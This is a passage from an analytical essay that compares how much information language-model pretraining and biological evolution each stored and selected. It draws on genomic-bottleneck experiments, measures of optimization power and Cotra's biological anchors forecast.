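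|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Random weights give chance accuracy, about 10 percent, on both tasks. Shuffling the generated weights for MNIST also reduced accuracy to chance, so the ability depended on how the weights were arranged. On a video game, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one.

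The generated networks for CIFAR-10 started with higher accuracy than a randomly initialized network but did not learn faster. Their accuracy followed the same curve from a later point. Some of what they inherited was useful for other tasks. On photographs of house numbers, starting from the compressed CIFAR-10 network worked as well as copying all its weights. But a genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, apparently because the network first had to unlearn the digits.

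These ratios compare parameter counts, not amounts of information. The small network for MNIST has about 2,000 parameters, which take 64,000 bits at 32 bits each, while Lotfi and colleagues compressed a different digit classifier to about 3,000 bits. The ratios are also far below the 160,000-fold compression that the human cortex would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the minimum size of their genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, since 34 binary digits are enough to label 10 billion of them. This doesn't show that so small a genome could generate a useful brain of that size.

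Their method also differs from biology because each generation's training shapes the next generation's genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, avoided this. They gave each network in a population a short period of gradient training, and its performance afterwards determined its chance of reproducing. Its offspring inherited the weights it had before training, with small random changes. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well, but nothing they learned passed directly to their offspring.

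After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks could balance a pole for only about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. On a second task, learning the attributes of various plants and animals, they also showed no improvement before training. But after 4,000 generations, they mastered it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

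Evolution made learning faster without improving initial performance, the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The speed-up is less impressive because the networks evolved on the same task they later learned, and every generation trained on it. The experiment also has no genomic bottleneck, since offspring inherit a full list of weights. Real brains develop from a small genome, and what the parents learned is not inherited. Neither method has both features.

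### Which budget pretraining resembles

A language model starts from random weights, so pretraining has to supply the equivalent of both what a child inherits and what it learns. This is the main reason to compare pretraining with evolution. Zador notes that AI researchers use "learning" for any process that extracts structure from data and stores it in a network's parameters, whereas neuroscientists use it for a lasting change in behaviour due to experience. Some of what a network learns may therefore correspond to what an animal has at birth.

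The amount of training data also suggests that pretraining is more like evolution than like one person's learning. At two tokens per word and a comfortable listening speed of 160 words per minute, someone would need more than 8,000 years to hear the example model's 1.4 trillion training tokens. After pretraining, a little more training can have a large effect. Morris and colleagues, for example, improved a model's mathematics by adjusting 13 numbers. This resembles an animal that learns quickly because it was born with the right circuits. Developers also copy the pretrained weights into every new version they fine-tune, much as a species passes on its genome, while the changes that learning makes to a person's synapses are lost when that person dies.

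However, pretraining changes each connection directly, using detailed feedback on every token. Natural selection acts only through which organisms reproduce, and it changes a genome that has to build the brain by means of rules. Language models have no such bottleneck. Much of what they learn is also what people learn after birth, such as the words of particular languages and the names of capital cities. On this view, the counterpart of the genome is the network's design and training procedure, which engineers improve over many generations of models. A network with random weights then already has some built-in structure. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small set of weights across a whole image, which Zheng and Meister compare to the way the retina repeats the same types of cells across the visual field.

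The 8,000 years of listening can support either side. A model may need so much text because it lacks the inherited structure that helps children learn, or because gradient training extracts less from each sentence than a brain does. The mechanism is a better guide for counting bits because it determines how much information each token or generation can add, and by that measure pretraining is closer to lifetime learning. The comparison with evolution is more useful for fine-tuning, where what matters is how much the model already knows beforehand.

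The size of the total also gives some support to comparing training with lifetime learning. The example model's regret of 88 billion bits is 14 times the raw size of the human genome, so a genome like ours could not carry that much information. It is less than three times the 32 billion bits that a person could take in over a lifetime at 10 bits per second. But regret probably overstates how much information the weights hold, and a much shorter description of the same model might fit into a genome.

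## Whether training or evolution applied more pressure

Whether training or evolution applied more pressure depends on what counts as pressure. The example model's weights probably hold more information than the human genome, but evolution ran for many more generations than training ran steps, and tested many more candidates. The table compares the two in five senses of pressure and marks figures that involve substantial extrapolation with a dagger. It assumes 700,000 training steps of 2 million tokens each (Qiu and colleagues put typical batches at a million tokens or more) and the 100 million generations that Worden allows for the evolution of animal brains.

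| Sense | Example model (bits) | Human lineage (bits) | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 1.12 trillion | 6.2 billion | Model, 180 times |
| Stored information | 70 billion† | 60 to 800 million, most plausibly 250 million | Model, about 280 times |
| Selected information | 2.7 trillion† | 100 million† for gains, 860 million† for upkeep | Model, about 2,800 times |
| Transmitted in total, at most | 4.1 trillion† | 60 billion† with 10,000 organisms, 6 trillion† with a million | Depends on the population |
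| Gained per step | 100,000† per training step | 0.6 to 8† per generation | Model, at least 10,000 times |

Stored information is the fairest measure of what each process left behind. If the model holds 70 billion bits, it holds 90 to 1,200 times as much as the genome, depending on the estimate for the genome. The 70 billion figure is very uncertain. A plain 4-bit file of the weights takes 280 billion bits, which would raise the ratio to as much as 4,700. But if the information grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as regret did in the fit by Finzi and colleagues, the ratio could be as low as 10. A billion bits for a model with a billion parameters would then scale to only 8 billion bits for the example model. Since every figure for the model is an upper limit, the genome could even hold more than the model, but only if about 0.01 bits per weight were enough to describe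 the model.

The estimate of the model's selected information scales up the 39 bits per weight that Scherlis and Belrose found for a small language model, which was probably already too high. The estimate can exceed the size of the model's file because it measures how unlikely the trained network would be to arise by chance, rather than how much space its weights take up.

The totals for transmitted information are ceilings. The model's ceiling depends on its training text, and evolution's comes from a limit that Hledík and colleagues proved, which allows a sexual population of 10,000 up to 600 bits per generation at a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. Evolution has the higher ceiling if the population averaged more than about 700,000. Most human ancestors since the first animals were probably small and numerous, so the average was probably above that. Neither the genome nor the weights could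 store anything close to these ceilings.

The gap in bits per step depends partly on what counts as a step. The genome gained 2.5 bits per generation (250 million bits over 100 million generations), while the model gained 100,000 bits per training step, 40,000 times as much. But a training step uses 2 million tokens. If a generation has 10,000 organisms, the model gained 0.05 bits per token and the genome gained 0.00025 bits per organism, so the gap is only 200 times. The genome's gain per organism would be smaller in a larger population.

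### Holding information against mutation

Much of the selection in evolution only prevents the loss of information. About one human child in 400 has no new harmful mutations, and selecting that child takes log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits, more than three times the average gain of 2.5 bits per generation. Over 100 million generations, preventing losses would take 860 million bits of selection, compared with Kimura's estimate of 100 million bits for all the gains. The 860 million figure is rough, because it applies today's human mutation rate to ancestors that probably had fewer mutations per generation.

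If selection stopped, the same mutation rate would change half of the functional letters in about 56 million generations. A file of weights could be copied that many times without changing, because computers detect and correct copying errors. Networks forget during training instead, because each update fits the weights to the current batch of text and can disturb what the network learned from earlier text.

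Suppose a model learns the population of a small town from a few pages and never sees the number again. Later updates may gradually make its answer wrong, and nothing in training will restore the right one. If the number keeps appearing in the training text, each error raises the loss and the next update corrects it, much as selection removes a harmful mutation. How often a fact appears therefore partly determines whether the model retains it.

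The requential code counts relearned information together with new information, so it is hard to tell how much of training goes into such repairs. A network also stops forgetting when training stops, whereas a species needs selection in every generation just to keep its genome working.

### Three positions

One position is that training wrote more information and is therefore the stronger optimizer. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay against predicting sudden jumps in AI abilities from human evolution, makes a similar case for learning in general. It assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in that time. It adds that each brain update probably accumulates more information than a generation of selection does. Death erases what an animal has learned, but humans pass some of it on.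 The essay concludes that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers avoid this waste by putting their computation into one large model instead of millions of small ones that they would throw away.

The factor of 100,000 overstates culture's contribution, because most of what people pass on is what their parents' generation already knew. A million children who learn the same language do not add a million languages' worth of information. Crediting gradient descent for everything in a language model's weights has a similar problem. People with evolved brains and thousands of years of culture wrote the training text, which already contained much of the structure the model learned, whereas natural selection operated without any such text.

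The opposite position is that evolution applied more pressure, because it searched more widely and its few bits generate whole organisms. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the size of the search, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that their brains performed 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations in total. Training the example model took about 6 × 10²³ operations, at the usual six per parameter per token. The argument about evolution's few bits comes from Zador's genomic bottleneck. Peck and Waxman's simple estimate of the information in the human genome is 49 megabytes, which they calculate would hold the text of only about 80 books.

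Neither Cotra nor Zador concludes that evolution was the stronger optimizer. Cotra's 10²¹ animals are mostly nematodes, tiny worms she uses as a stand-in for the average ancestor. Worms that died on other branches of the family tree added no information to the human genome. The genome is also compact partly because it relies on a living cell to work and on years of experience to develop the brain it builds.

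A third position is that the totals cannot be compared. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that natural selection shapes the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, chosen by engineers. On this view, gradient descent should be compared with the way a brain changes its synapses. The totals also use different reference distributions, a random network for training and what mutation would produce without selection for evolution. Worden adds that the number of bits in a genome has no simple relationship to the information in an organism's observable traits.

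This position is right about any overall ranking, but a narrower comparison is still possible. We can compare the lengths of the two descriptions for a receiver who already has everything needed to use them, such as a living cell for the genome or a computer and the network's design for the weights. The weights probably have the longer description, but that doesn't make training the better optimizer, because the cell and the computer contribute different amounts to the result.

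### Optimization power as a common scale

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power scores results rather than descriptions, so it might seem to avoid these problems. It depends only on how unlikely it would be to get an outcome at least as good without optimization. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

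We can apply this to a neural network by asking how often random weights would do at least as well as the trained ones. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) defines a trained network's information content as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network fits the training data. If 1,000 out of a million equally likely networks fit, the information content is about 10 bits, while specifying one particular network out of the million would take about 20. A sender could describe a network that fits by giving the seed of a random number generator and the number of draws until one fits. With a probability above 99.9 percent, writing down the number of draws takes at most 10 bits more than the information content.

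Scherlis and Belrose count only networks that make nearly the same predictions as the trained one. Yudkowsky's measure would also count other networks that predict text equally well, so the 2.7 trillion bits for the example model overstate the optimization power of its training by an unknown amount.

The choice of reference matters even more. Suppose the default is random binary digits instead of random weights, and the receiver decodes the digits as a requential message to get a student model. If a 70-billion-bit message produces a student as good as the example model, random digits will produce one that good with a probability of at least 1 in 2 to the power of 70 billion. The optimization power is then at most 70 billion bits, almost 40 times less than with random weights.

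For evolution, choosing the ranking is as much of a problem as choosing the reference. Fitness is the obvious choice, and Peck and Waxman's reproductive information uses it, but many bacteria outrank humans if fitness means only the number of offspring. Specifying a bacterium with 5 million DNA letters takes at most 10 million bits, so the human genome would score no more than that, well below even the lowest estimate of the information it stores. We could instead rank only organisms that live as humans do, but then much of the score would depend on how narrowly we define that way of life.

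A common scale would also need one ranking for both genomes and language models. We can't rank language models by their number of offspring, or genomes by how well they predict text. We could compare the abilities of the finished systems, but a person's abilities depend on upbringing as well as genes. *Measuring Optimization Power* discusses a similar ambiguity in the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, when they wrote the program, but the program runs a new search in every game. Likewise, we could credit evolution only for producing a brain that can learn, or also for everything each brain learns.

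Yudkowsky says that we cannot calculate exact optimization powers for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal standard. It helps make a comparison precise because anyone using it must state a ranking and a reference. But neither has a natural choice that fits both a genome and a language model, so we cannot use the measure to determine whether training or evolution was stronger.

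### Why bits do not measure the difficulty of the search

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure doesn't account for the number of trials. One of them distinguished power, which is visible in the result, from effort or pressure, which depends on how many steps the search takes and how much work each step requires. Another compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. A random guess can be equally unlikely to hit the highest point in both, but climbing uphill is guaranteed to reach it only in the first. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target and that effort was a separate question.

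Memorizing random text can store many bits with little difficulty. For example, one type of sequence in the capacity experiments has 64 tokens and contains 704 bits. A learner that guessed one token at a time from the 2,048 possibilities, and found out after each guess whether it was right, would need about 1,000 guesses per token on average, or about 66,000 for the whole sequence. A network may need many repetitions, but it does not have to find the right token by chance, because the training text provides the token and the gradient shows how to make it more likely.

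Suppose a short program unscrambles a file with a secret 40-bit key. Everything except the key is public, and every wrong key produces meaningless noise, so a key with 39 correct digits is no more useful than one with 20. Finding the key takes about 550 billion guesses on average, about 8 million times as many as finding the random text. Optimization power is 704 bits for the text and 40 for the key, so ranking the two by optimization power gives the wrong order of difficulty.

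The difference comes from the feedback. If the learner found out only whether all 64 tokens were right, guessing the random text would be hopeless, because there are about 10²¹² possible sequences. If it found out whether each digit of the key was right, 40 guesses would be enough. Similarly, in evolution, finding Worden's 40-bit sense organ in one leap would take about a trillion organisms, but finding it in ten useful 4-bit steps would take only about 160, at 16 per step. Spreading each step through the population takes much longer than finding it.

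The size of a search is also a poor guide to the number of bits it finds. The best of M random candidates is typically about a one-in-M result, worth log₂ M bits. If each of Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations had tested a complete random genome, the best genome would be worth about 136 bits. If each operation in the example model's training run had tested a random network, the best network would be worth 79 bits. Evolution and training could both store millions of times more because they kept partial successes and built on them.

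Selection can add many bits where small changes help, but it gets stuck where parts are useless without each other, as in the NK model with the strongest interactions. So most of the bits in the genome were probably added through a series of small improvements. A large population doesn't show that those bits were hard to find, which weakens the argument that evolution did more because its search was larger.

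A larger total for training likewise doesn't show that a network is more capable, or that its training solved a harder problem. If the example model memorized random tokens, it could hold 252 billion bits, over three times the estimate for ordinary training, but it would be useless for anything except reciting them.

### The genome and evolution anchors

Cotra's forecast treated the size of the genome and the computation done by evolution as separate quantities. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Each of her six hypotheses started from a biological quantity, which she called an anchor.

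The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It also assumes that the model performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, somewhat more than her estimate for the brain, and that each training example lasts between one and 32 years of simulated experience. Using a scaling law to estimate the number of examples, she got a median of 3 × 10³³ operations. The evolution anchor multiplies 10²¹ animals by 10,000 operations per second each and by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. The estimate based on the computation evolution involved is therefore about 30 million times larger than the one based on the information it left in the genome.

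Her parameter count is more reasonable than its derivation. The derivation includes the whole genome, although selection protects only about 8 percent of it, and assigns 8 bits to each parameter. These errors partly cancel. At the requential rate of 1 bit per parameter, 250 million bits of functional DNA would correspond to 250 million parameters, a third of her figure. She acknowledges in a footnote that not all of that DNA concerns the brain.

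Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. It would need millions of operations per parameter at each time step, while an ordinary network performs between 1 and 100. If such a compact design were easy to find, researchers would already have used it to save money. She also pointed out that mice have genomes about as large as ours. Under the genome anchor, training a network a tenth the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million, but nobody had managed it. She found it more plausible to use the genome as a guide to how much of a model's training must involve long tasks, and gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 percent.

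She also gave the evolution anchor 10 percent, and assigned another 10 percent to the chance that even more computation would be necessary. She saw several ways to improve on natural selection. Population size depends on what a habitat can support rather than on what makes a search efficient, and luck strongly affects which animals survive. She also mentioned AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ operations, less than one second of evolution by her estimate, but it could do far more than the first animals with neurons. By the same estimate, the example model's training amounts to about 0.06 seconds of evolution.

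Later work has questioned the 10⁴¹ figure but changed it only slightly. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation could run on all the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. The total is 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations if the computation is as efficient as the human brain's, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ if it is only as efficient as the whole body's. They regard both as upper limits, which would make Cotra's figure at least two to five times too high. They had first hoped to estimate the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which her figure leaves out, but made little progress.

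In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but defends the method as a way to set bounds. The evolution anchor is better for setting an upper bound than for measuring evolution's strength, because an upper bound can include a lot of wasted computation.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the central date in Cotra's forecast, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. It attributes most of the error to algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, not roughly 1.3 times as Cotra had assumed. It also reports that the forecast barely changes if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days. The error in the date is therefore not evidence for or against the genome and evolution anchors. The article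 gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.
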